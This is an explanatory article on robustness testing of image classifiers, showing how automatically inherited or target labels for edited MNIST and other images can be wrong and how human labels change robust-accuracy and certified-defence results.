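# Wrong automatic labels on semantically modified images, and how human labels change robustness results

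## What does it mean for a modified image to have a correct label?

To test an image classifier's robustness, a tester modifies pictures that people have already labelled and counts how often the classifier still names them correctly. This requires a correct label for every modified picture. Most studies assign these labels by a rule, without anyone looking at the modified pictures. Each picture either keeps the label of the original or takes the class that the edit aimed at. The label is correct as long as the modified picture shows that class. If an edit happens to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 but the picture keeps the label "3", a classifier that correctly answers "8" is marked wrong.

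An *automatic label* is a label that a rule or program gives to a modified image without anyone looking at the image. It is an *inherited label* if it comes from the source image, and a *target label* if it is the class that the editor, or the person instructing an image generator, meant to produce. A *human label* is the class that a stated share of human annotators give to the modified image.

### Classifiers, test sets and attacks

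An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list. An image's label is its true class, such as "panda" for a photograph of a panda. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the percentage of correct answers it gives on a test set of labelled images kept out of its training. A classifier returns a class for any input of the right size. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal, with no error message.

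Research in this field often uses three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 of them in the test set. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet holds larger photographs in much more specific classes, such as goldfinch and hermit crab.

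An adversarial attack modifies an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a panda picture that a network classifies correctly and a second picture that looks identical to humans but that the same network gets wrong. The attacker finds the second picture by searching for the small change to the pixels that most increases the network's error.

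*Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked images on which the classifier's answer matches the label used for scoring. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 93.68% of the test images right before an attack and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. The robust accuracy figure comes from standard scoring, which gives each attacked image the label of its original photograph.

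### Measuring the size of a change

Most attacks must keep the modified image x′ within a distance ε of the original x, a limit called a *norm bound*. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and it would not be an error for the classifier to change its answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used distances, ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, all of which compare the two images pixel by pixel.

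An image might have four greyscale pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing these values to 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 gives differences of 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, so the distance is 2.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.4.

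An ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 excludes this change because the third pixel moved too far, but a bound of 0.4 allows it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that an ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each pixel but lets an attack alter all of them. With ε = 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, an attack can shift all 784 pixels by up to nearly a third of the way from black to white. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is much tighter at 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

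None of these distances measures what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. They then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible. A good classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any ℓ2 bound that allows one change also allows the other.

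### The label oracle

Tramèr and colleagues define a correct label by assuming a *label oracle*, O, an idealised judge that takes any image and returns its true class, or ⊥ ("no class") if the image belongs to none of the classes in the task. The same five researchers had used an oracle a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019), but that oracle had no ⊥, so formally it had to assign every image, even a smudge, to some class.

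Researchers have no oracle that gives the correct label of a modified image, so they ask people and turn the answers into a label in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label when at least 70% of annotators agreed on it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" button for images that belonged to no class. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines the label as the class annotators choose most often. The choice of rule can change the result. If 45% of annotators read a digit as a 3, 40% read it as an 8 and the rest give up, the label is 3 under the most-frequent-answer rule, but the image has no label under the 70% rule.

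Fazlija and colleagues also require that the source image have exactly one correct label and that the classifier predict it before the attack. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by switching the classifier from one acceptable label to another, or by leaving unchanged an image that the classifier already mislabeled.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance good enough to replace the oracle is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Such a distance would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a norm bound could guarantee an unchanged label. Anyone who had this distance could also classify every image correctly. They could take one labelled example of each class, measure how far a new image lies from each example, and give it the class of the nearest.

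### Two kinds of adversarial example

With the oracle in place, there are two answers to track when someone modifies an image: the classifier's, C(x′), and the oracle's, O(x′). Suppose both agree on the label y of the original. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, define the two kinds of adversarial example by a pair of conditions each:

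- A *perturbation-based adversarial example* has C(x′) ≠ y and O(x′) = y. The true class stays the same and the classifier's answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues use the name "sensitivity-based" for it.
- An *invariance-based adversarial example* has C(x′) = y and O(x′) ≠ y. The true class changes and the classifier's answer stays the same.

For invariance-based adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues add the condition that O(x′) is not ⊥, so the modified image must show another class of the task. They also bound the norm of the modification, since otherwise the attack would be trivial. An attacker could start from any 3 and submit an unmodified 8 that the classifier misclassifies as a 3.

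Rauter and colleagues illustrate both kinds with two modified versions of one handwritten 3 from MNIST. In the first, faint changes across the image make the classifier output 5, while people still read a 3. In the second, changes to the digit's shape make people read an 8, while the classifier still outputs 3, so C(x′) = 3 and O(x′) = 8. An edit of the second kind can be small. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that became a 5 when only 20 of its 784 pixels were changed.

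The table sets out what happens if a tester gives the inherited label, 3, to every modified version of that digit.

| Classifier's answer | People still read 3 | People now read 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | correct, and scored as correct | invariance-based adversarial example, scored as correct |
| 5 | perturbation-based adversarial example, scored as an error | wrong answer, scored as an error |
| 8 | perturbation-based adversarial example, scored as an error | correct answer, scored as an error |

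So an inherited label can raise or lower a score, by an amount that depends on how many edits change the class and what the classifier predicts for those images. The same problem arises in training, where a network may receive the 8 labeled "3". Rauter and colleagues found that the algorithm they used to edit digits mislabeled its own output.

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a modified image keeps its original label. Tramèr and colleagues' formal definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example requires only that the classifier's answer change and that the modified image x′ stay within ε of the original image x. They state separately, as an assumption, that the correct label O(x′) is still the original label y. Their formula for robust error also depends on this assumption, because it counts a classifier as wrong on x if any permitted change Δ gives C(x +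 Δ) ≠ y.

### Same class, different class, no class

An edit can have three outcomes for the oracle. The image may keep its class, it may move to another class of the task (a *label-changed image*), or people may be unable to assign it to any class of the task (an *unlabelable image*). *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows one example of each, all from generated digits on which a classifier's answer differed from the expected label. One is a 9 that people also read as a 9. Another is plainly a digit, but not the one given by the generator's label. The third is not a digit.

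Researchers use the word "invalid" in two different ways. For Riccio and Tonella, who come from software testing, an input is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, and Maryam and colleagues use the word in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked photograph invalid if it shows an object of the wrong class ("deceptive") or no clear object ("ambiguous"). A 3 that has turned into a clear 8 is therefore valid under the first definition but invalid under the second. Because the two groups' rates of invalid images measure different things, the terms "label-changed" and "unlabelable" are safer.

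The distinction also determines how a tester can handle a bad label. People can supply the correct label for a label-changed image. The tester can only remove an unlabelable image, because it has no correct label and the classifier, which must still name a class, cannot be right.

A modified image can have a correct label even if it looks odd. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally altered dog may look quite unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) likewise accepts any image with a recognisable class, even if it looks unrealistic.

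### Why copying the label once seemed safe

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described changes too small for people to perceive. The paper assumed that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that on ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the attacked images from the originals. The assumption was therefore reasonable for these images, and copying the original labels to them was harmless.

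There was also some support for less subtle changes. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites a study with 349 participants in which nearly everyone could still recognise MNIST digits with fewer than 44 altered pixels, and 90% could with fewer than 112. This is reassuring about the distortions those participants saw, but it doesn't cover an editor who picks pixels to draw a different digit. Turning the 3 into a 5 took fewer than 22 altered pixels.

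Researchers then began to change images in ways that people were supposed to notice. A *semantic edit* alters content that a person can see and name, such as a shape, an object, an attribute or the scene. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted hue and saturation uniformly across all pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving the brightness value fixed. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image, stopping when the classifier failed. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for an ordinary network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for one trained on attacked images to resist the attack (adversarial training).

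Hosseini and Poovendran's definition requires that people see the same object in the original and modified images. A program cannot evaluate human vision, so their algorithm instead checks that the brightness value is unchanged. They reasoned that people name objects by shape more than by colour, which is plausible for trucks and frogs but much less so for telling lemons from limes. They judged the objects in the recoloured images recognisable but ran no study with annotators, so the 5.7% depends on labels inherited from the original images.

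Song and colleagues went further in the same year and generated pictures from scratch, without a source image. They compare this to manufacturing a new stop sign, with a different font or size, instead of putting stickers on an old one. Such a picture has a target label but no source image to inherit a label from. Song and colleagues therefore could not assume they knew the true class, as earlier work did when the attacked image stayed close to a labelled one, so they paid people to check the pictures' classes.

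By 2019, attackers were recolouring objects with trained colourisation networks, as in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), and editing single attributes of faces. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed features such as hair colour or glasses to mislead face verification systems, where the "class" is a person's identity. They used 17 attributes that they described as identity-preserving. They collected 2,620 judgements from 77 participants on whether the images looked reasonable, but they assumed that each edited face still belonged to the same person.

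Sometimes the assumption holds well. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 generated pictures of scenes and objects, and their majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2%. Agreement was 99.7% when the attack added fine noise and 98.7% when it made coarser style changes, a few of which left the picture unrecognisable. But these figures cover only one generator and twelve classes, and newer attacks permit larger changes. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, vary an object's pose, viewpoint or background, and call it essential that the object stay identifiable.

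Some recent definitions use human labels instead of assuming that an edit preserves the original label. Fazlija and colleagues count an image as an unrestricted adversarial example only if annotators' most frequent label is the same before and after the edit. Definitions of norm-bounded attacks still rely on the assumption. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) defines a successful untargeted attack as one in which the classifier's prediction differs from y, the label of the unmodified image.

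## How does an algorithm label an edited digit, and where does it go wrong?

An algorithm that edits a picture of a digit can give the result the class of the source picture (the inherited label) or the class the edit was meant to produce (the target label). Either label can be wrong, because neither depends on what the finished picture shows.

In some artificial tasks, a program can instead compute the true class with a formula, which nobody has for handwritten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues used a task in which each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The class is the sphere the point lies on. If an attacker moves a point from one sphere to the other, a program can find the new class by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

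### When each label is correct

An inherited label is correct if the edit doesn't change the true class (O(x′) = O(x)). In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) include this condition in their definition of an adversarial perturbation and call it "label invariant". They point out that their formula for robust accuracy measures stability, not correctness, because it omits the condition. The robust-error formula of Tramèr and colleagues omits it too.

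Muthukumar and colleagues change a photograph of a rose hip in four ways of equal ℓ∞ size, 240/255. The image still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a shift in colour saturation. The fourth change turns it into a picture of another class, although a smaller step in the same direction still leaves a rose hip. A label inherited from the original image can therefore be right for a small edit and wrong for a larger edit of the same sort. They call such a direction "unsafe", and they find unsafe directions by looking from an image towards training images of other classes. The digit-editing algorithm described below deliberately moves its source image towards a training image of another class.

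Software testers rely on inherited labels too. Riccio and Tonella examined five tools that generate test images for neural networks, and all five rely on the assumption that an edited image keeps its original label. One of them, DLFuzz, adds noise to the pixels. Another, Sinvad, changes one number in the compressed code that a generative model turns into an image. DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points. This changes the digit's shape, which determines whether it is a 3 or an 8. The study's 220 human assessors found that the tools did not always preserve the label.

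Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, describe the same copying as common practice when developers train classifiers on attacked images. They add that an inherited label can be partly wrong. Suppose everyone reads a set of images as 3s, and after an attack one reading in ten is some other digit. If every image keeps the label "3", the set has the equivalent of at least 10% wrong labels, even though 3 remains the best single answer for each image.

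A target label is correct only if O(x′) = t, where t is the intended class, so the edit must remove enough of the old digit and draw enough of the new one. When t differs from the source's class, at most one of the inherited and target labels is correct, and both are wrong if the edit produces a third digit or a shape that people can't name.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues wanted edits that change the class people see without changing classifiers' predictions. Their algorithm doesn't use a classifier. It is designed to change the digit by altering as few pixels as possible, because they expected that most classifiers' predictions would then stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an 8 as the source image in the 2019 version of the work.

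The algorithm first takes every training image not labeled "8" and makes many altered copies of each, using rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears (slants) of up to 20% and resizing of up to 50%. It then picks the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the example this is a 3, which the rotation and resizing have lined up with the 8.

Every altered copy keeps the label of the training image it came from, so the algorithm depends on inherited labels even before it edits the 8. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that these labels are correct because they consider small rotations and shifts less likely to change a digit's class than pixel changes within a norm bound. That seems right for most digits, but the limits are fairly generous. A 7 tilted by 20 degrees may look like a slanted 1, and a digit enlarged by half may lose part of a stroke at the edge of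 the frame. The search probably makes this worse because it picks the copy most like an 8, and a 3 distorted until it looks like an 8 is a very good match. Jacobsen and colleagues used their human study to check the assumption and left out edits that violated it. They also found that the attack succeeded more often if they first removed the least typical 20% of the training images.

Next, the algorithm marks the pixels where the 8 and the aligned 3 differ by more than 0.5 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). It marks a pixel with brightness 0.9 in the 8 and 0.1 in the 3, but not one with 0.7 and 0.3, since the difference is only 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary. If the stroke that distinguishes the two digits is faint, the algorithm may leave it unmarked, and no later step can add it to the edit.

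Many of the marked pixels have nothing to do with the class, since even two people's 3s differ in many pixels because of handwriting. To separate the useful changes from the rest, the algorithm groups the marked pixels with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping closely related points. It then tries every combination of groups, copying the pixels in each combination from the 3 into the 8.

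The example has three groups, which give eight combinations, including the empty one that leaves the 8 unchanged. Only one group matters for the class. Jacobsen and colleagues show three of the resulting pictures. One does not become a 3, another becomes a 3 but has unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and the last becomes a 3 with the smallest change.

All eight candidates have the inherited label 8 and the target label 3. If the one important group alone determines the class, the four combinations that contain it show a 3 and the other four show an 8. Using either the inherited label or the target label for all eight would then be right for only half of them. A person could tell the 3s from the 8s at a glance, but the algorithm has to do it without human help.

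### Choosing a candidate without asking anyone

For this step, Jacobsen and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, whose generator turns random numbers into pictures resembling its training images. They follow *Defense-GAN* (2018), a method that protects classifiers by replacing a suspicious image with the closest picture the generator can produce. The method starts from several random inputs and gradually adjusts each one to bring the generator's picture closer to the given image. If it finds a close match, the image probably resembles the digits the generator was trained on. The search is approximate, so a bad match can also mean that it missed a closer picture.

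An ordinary generator can draw an untouched 8 as well as a finished 3, so a close match to its output wouldn't show that the edit had changed the class. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore use a generator that takes a class as input (an AC-GAN) and score how likely a candidate is as a picture of a given class. They report that this process halves the number of changed pixels on average. The final edits change an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%.

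A score of this kind can be a poor guide to the class. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied flow models, which compute exactly how likely an image is for each class. Their best MNIST model classified 99.3% of the digits correctly by comparing each image's ten class scores, but those scores hardly changed with the class. With ten classes, a lead of about 6 (in base-10 logarithms) is enough to give one class a probability of 99.999%, while an image's log-likelihood is in the thousands and varies from image to image by much more than 6. A digit's score under the wrong class therefore doesn't look unusual.

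If a program ranks different candidates by their raw score as a 3, a cleanly drawn picture that is still an 8 could outrank a ragged picture that people would read as a 3. The risk is smaller here than with unrelated images, because all the candidates come from the same 8 and share most of their pixels. A program could also reduce the risk by comparing each candidate's score as a 3 with its score as an 8.

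Generative models may do better at rejecting half-finished digits. When Fetaya and colleagues blended two MNIST digits pixel by pixel, their model gave the blends far lower likelihoods than real digits. On CIFAR-10, however, they found that blends got higher likelihoods than the two photographs that went into them. That doesn't seem to be true of all generative models, since *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) tested a later design that gave blended images lower likelihoods. None of these experiments used an AC-GAN, so they show how the scoring step could fail but not how often it did.

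### The simpler version with an ℓ∞ bound

The edit of the 8 keeps the ℓ0 distance small, but it can turn any pixel it changes from white to black. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 doesn't allow changes that large. Under this bound, Jacobsen and colleagues use a simpler procedure without clustering.

They align the training images as before but choose in advance which classes to aim at. For a 1, the algorithm looks only for a 7 or a 4, because these gave more convincing results. It then moves the source towards the chosen image x* as far as the bound permits. For each pixel i this amounts to

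x′ᵢ = xᵢ + (x*ᵢ − xᵢ), with the part in brackets cut off at −ε and +ε.

With ε = 0.3, a white pixel that should turn black stops at 0.7, and a black pixel that should turn white stops at 0.3, so the stroke that should disappear is still more than twice as bright as the one that should replace it. With ε = 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the old stroke is one and a half times as bright. At ε = 0.5, the two would be equal. In all these cases the image has changed only part of the way to the target, but the algorithm assigns the target label regardless of how far it has changed.

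A program may interpret the grey strokes in such a picture quite differently from a person. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding an image edited with ε = 0.3 restores the original digit almost exactly. In their example, a 1 edited to look like a 4 is identical to the original 1 after rounding, so the classifier gives both images the same label.

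### What people saw in the edited digits

To test whether the edits worked, the researchers recruited 40 people to classify 100 digits each. Half of the digits were unmodified MNIST images and half were edits. The 2019 version used 100 edits of each type, ℓ0 and ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3. If the evaluators saw every edited digit equally often, each one got about ten answers.

All the evaluators correctly labelled the same 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% of them were right about the other two. So when they disagreed about an edited digit, the edit was almost certainly the cause, rather than careless clicking.

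For the edited digits, Jacobsen and colleagues counted how often at least 70% of the people who saw a picture gave it the same class:

| Type of edit | Agreed on the original class | Agreed on a different class | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 74 | 14 | 12 |

By this standard the inherited label was right for only 34 of the 100 ℓ0 edits. The target label was right for at most 48, but the exact number is unknown because the researchers do not report how often the new class matched the algorithm's target. For the other 18 pictures neither label had enough support. With ε = 0.3 the inherited label was right for 74 out of 100, and the target label for at most 14. Each picture got only about ten answers, so one person's answer could move a digit from one column to another, and small differences in this table don't mean much.

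In the 2020 version, Tramèr and colleagues list 55 of the ℓ0 edits as changed, 34 as unchanged and 18 as without agreement, which adds up to 107 although there were only 100 pictures. The 2019 version has 48 instead of 55, which gives the right total, so 48 is very likely the correct count at the 70% threshold.

A table in the 2019 version gives success rates of 55% for ℓ0 and 21% for ℓ∞, but the text next to it gives 48% and 14%. The higher rates probably come from a more lenient rule. When the researchers later tested classifiers, they sorted the edits by the class that received the most votes, with no threshold. If 7 of the 18 undecided ℓ0 pictures and 7 of the 12 undecided ℓ∞ pictures leaned towards a new class, the totals would be exactly 55 and 21. Neither version of the paper confirms this explanation.

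The 2020 version adds a looser bound and a set of digits that people edited by hand with a pixel editor. It reports that the label changed for these shares of the edits:

| Bound | Edited by the algorithm | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At ε = 0.3, the hand edits did barely better than the algorithm, which suggests that the bound was the main obstacle. At ε = 0.4, people could change the class of nearly nine in ten digits, while the algorithm changed fewer than four in ten under the same bound. Most of the algorithm's failures at ε = 0.4 therefore came from how it chose its edits, unless the hand editors happened to start from easier digits. The algorithm moves every pixel towards one training image, which is a crude way to draw a new digit, whereas a person can use the full ε on the pixels that affect which digit people see.

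The hand edits also show that an algorithm's success rate is a bad estimate of how safe an inherited label is. At ε = 0.4, most of the digits that people edited by hand did not keep their class, though the automated edits alone might suggest that most digits do. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a bound that is safe for one pair may be too loose for another.

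The inherited label is wrong for at least 37% of the automated edits at ε = 0.4, because people saw a different class in those images. The target label is wrong for at least the other 63%, where people did not agree on any new class. Switching from inherited to target labels would correct some of the first group but mislabel the second. Tramèr and colleagues scored classifiers on these images against the human evaluators' answers instead of either label.

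Rauter and colleagues had to make the same choice when they reused the algorithm to generate 500 edited digits for a training experiment. They describe the algorithm's label as the label of the starting input, which makes it an inherited label. An inherited label is odd for an algorithm designed to change the class, because it is correct only when the edit fails. Rauter and colleagues also asked ten people to label all 500 digits and gave each digit the class chosen most often.

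## How much does a robustness score change when people supply the labels?

Once people have labelled the edited images, a tester can score a model's answers against both the inherited labels and the human labels. The two scores can differ only because of images whose class the edit changed or destroyed.

### The formula linking the two scores

As before, x is a source image with label y, x′ is the modified image and O(x′) is its true class, which human labels approximate. The classifier's answer, written C(x′) above, is f(x′) here. P(...) is the share of modified images for which the statement in brackets is true. The two scores are:

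- inherited-label score = P(f(x′) = y)
- human-label score = P(f(x′) = O(x′))

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines the same two quantities and calls them "corrupted-instance" and "error-region" robustness accuracy. Liu works with the first and notes that the true class of a perturbed input is usually inaccessible.

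Suppose for now that people can name every modified image, and let q be the share of label-changed images. For the other images, O(x′) = y, so both scores count the same answers as correct. If s is the share of correct answers among those images, then:

- inherited-label score = (1 − q)·s + q·P(f = y | label changed)
- human-label score = (1 − q)·s + q·P(f = O | label changed)

The vertical bar means "among", so P(f = y | label changed) is the share of label-changed images for which the classifier gives the old class. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

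human − inherited = q · [P(f = O | label changed) − P(f = y | label changed)].

The part in square brackets lies between −1 and +1, so human labels can't move the score by more than q in either direction. If the classifier assigns a label-changed image to a third class, its prediction is wrong under both labels, so the image doesn't affect the difference.

No answer can be correct for an unlabelable image, so testers need to decide separately whether to score these images. If they make up a share u of all images and a tester keeps them in the human-label score, the right-hand side of the formula gets an extra term, −u·P(f = y | unlabelable). It is fairer to remove these images from both scores and calculate q from the rest.

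Suppose that 70 of 100 edited digits keep their class, 20 change class and 10 become smudges. A classifier gives the old class for 63 of the 70 and for all of the other 30. Its inherited-label score is 93% and its human-label score is 63%. Without the smudges, the scores are 83/90 (92%) and 63/90 (70%). The gap is now 20/90, or 22 points, which equals q.

### Errors in both directions

An inherited label flatters a classifier that ignores a real change of class, and penalises one that notices it. Suppose that 80 of 100 edited digits keep their class and 20 change, so q = 0.2, and that two invented classifiers give these answers:

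| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 unchanged digits | 70 | 70 |
| Old class on the 20 changed digits | 20 | 2 |
| New class on the 20 changed digits | 0 | 15 |
| Third class on the 20 changed digits | 0 | 3 |
| Inherited-label score | 90% | 72% |
| Human-label score | 70% | 85% |

For A, the formula gives 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.20, a loss of 20 points. For B, it gives 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.10) = +0.13, a gain of 13 points. A scores 18 points higher than B with inherited labels, although B gives more correct answers.

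The two-spheres task described earlier is an extreme case of inherited labels inflating a robustness score. Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier that uses only 490 of the 500 numbers in each input but still reaches nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary test data. An attacker can take any point on the inner sphere and enlarge the ten unused numbers until the point lies on the outer sphere. The other 490 numbers stay the same, so the classifier gives the same answer. If it classified the original points correctly, it scores 100% on the moved points with inherited labels and 0% with true labels.

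The opposite error also occurs with real classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with no defence against attacks on images that people labelled differently after edits at ε = 0.4. It gave the same class as people for 51% of them, and inherited labels would count all of those answers as errors. It gave the old class for at most 49%, so switching to human labels could not lower its score on these images.

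### A certified defence at ε = 0.4

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the image within a norm bound can change the classifier's answer. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained digit classifiers with this kind of defence. They want the network to answer y for every image within ε of a test image labelled y.

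The network gives each class a numerical score and picks the class with the highest score. For each test image, a program compares class y with every other class and computes a lower limit on the difference between their scores (y's score minus the other's) across all permitted changes. If all these limits are above zero, no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

The program can't try every image, so it works with ranges. With ε = 0.4, a pixel of brightness 0.5 can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, and a black pixel any value from 0 to 0.4. If part of the network computes twice the first pixel minus the second, the result lies between 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2 and 2 × 0.9 − 0 = 1.8. In this method, called interval bound propagation, the program carries such ranges through the network, layer by layer, to the final scores. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so an image may fail the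 check even though no attack on it would succeed. During training, Zhang and colleagues combine the method with another that gives narrower ranges but takes more computation.

At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, their best model failed the check on 12.06% of test images, which leaves a certified accuracy of 87.94%. It misclassified 2.17% of the unmodified images, and 9.47% when a 200-step attack modified them. Its worst-case accuracy at this bound is therefore between 87.94% and 90.53%. However, all of these figures use the original image's label.

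Tramèr and colleagues, who cite the guarantee as 87%, ran the pre-trained model on their edited digits, all within the same bound:

| Edits at ε = 0.4 | Label changed (q) | 1 − q | Match with original labels | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by the algorithm | 37% | 63% | 96% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | 88% | 12% | not reported | 12% |

The match rates with human labels equal 1 − q, as expected of a model that almost never changes its answer. A classifier that always repeats a correct answer for the source image scores 100% with inherited labels but only 1 − q with human labels, because that is the share of images that kept their class.

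For the automated edits, the percentages are also counts out of 100 images. If people saw a new class in 37 images, the 33-point gap means the model labelled 33 more of them with the old class than with the new one, so it recognised the new class in at most two. The paper's introduction gives the match with people as 60%, while its results section gives 63%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With 60%, the model can't have recognised the new class in any of the 37.

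The fit with 1 − q may be slightly less exact than it looks, because the values of q come from the 70% rule, while the matches with human labels use the most frequent answer. Taking the most frequent answer also gives a class to images on which people barely agreed, so few if any images count as unlabelable here.

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) proves a related lower limit. Accuracy on modified images, judged by their true labels, is at least the accuracy on unmodified images minus q, minus the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues' best model was about 98% accurate on unmodified digits. If its answer changed for 2% of the automated edits, the limit would be 98 − 37 − 2 = 59%. The observed 63% is close to this minimum, whereas a classifier whose answers changed along with the true labels could score far above it.

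Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% on hand-made edits as no better than chance, which is 10% for ten digits. But the model isn't choosing labels at random, because its score depends on how many of the edits changed the digit's class. It would score close to 0% if all 50 had and close to 98% if none had, while random choice would score about 10% in either case. The 12% is also only six digits out of 50, and a much larger set of similar edits could plausibly give anything from about 6% to 24%.

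The guarantee covers every image within the bound, including these edits, which a researcher made specifically to change the class and which may not represent typical images. For 44 of the 50 digits, the researcher found an image within the bound for which the model's label differs from the one people give. Judged by human labels, the model's robust accuracy on those 50 digits is therefore at most 12%, and better edits could only lower that upper bound.

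The same problem is smaller at the more common bound of ε = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues certified 92.98% accuracy at that bound, while hand edits changed the label of 26% of digits. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on at most 74% of those edits.

### Why the proof is still valid

Tramèr and colleagues call the proof mathematically correct, and their results don't contradict it. The proof concerns the network's calculations and the source image's class y, not the class of x′. It supports a claim about accuracy on attacked images only under the usual assumption that O(x′) = y for every image within the bound, and the edited digits violate that assumption.

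Zhang and colleagues describe the share of images that fail the check as a guaranteed upper bound on the test error under any ℓ∞ perturbation. This is true if an error means any answer other than the inherited label. But suppose an error means a wrong answer about the image shown. Once a program has verified a source digit, the classifier must give the old class for every permitted edit, so it is certain to be wrong on any that turn the image into another digit. An attacker can be sure that such an edit will succeed without running the classifier.

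In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer for every input. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that no perturbation can change its answer, but it also misses every change of class. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) use the same example in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* to argue that certified robustness guarantees that a prediction stays constant, not that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues' measure is stricter, because an image counts as verified only if the classifier also labels the source image correctly. A classifier that always answered "3" would have a certified accuracy of about 10% on MNIST. The 87% is therefore a good result on the original digits, but it doesn't extend to edited digits that show something else.

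Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Position* that people expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than certificates deliver, and that these expectations can create security risks.

### Constant label or true label

Theorists had already separated these two requirements before Tramèr and colleagues published their results. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, define two kinds of risk, where the "ball" around x is the set of all inputs within the permitted distance of x. In the notation used here:

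- constant-in-the-ball risk = P(some x′ in the ball around x has f(x′) ≠ O(x))
- exact-in-the-ball risk = P(some x′ in the ball around x has f(x′) ≠ O(x′))

The certificate limits the first risk, but the comparison with human labels shows that the second is high. Gourdeau and colleagues note that neither risk limits the other, and describe a case in which the first is zero and the second is not.

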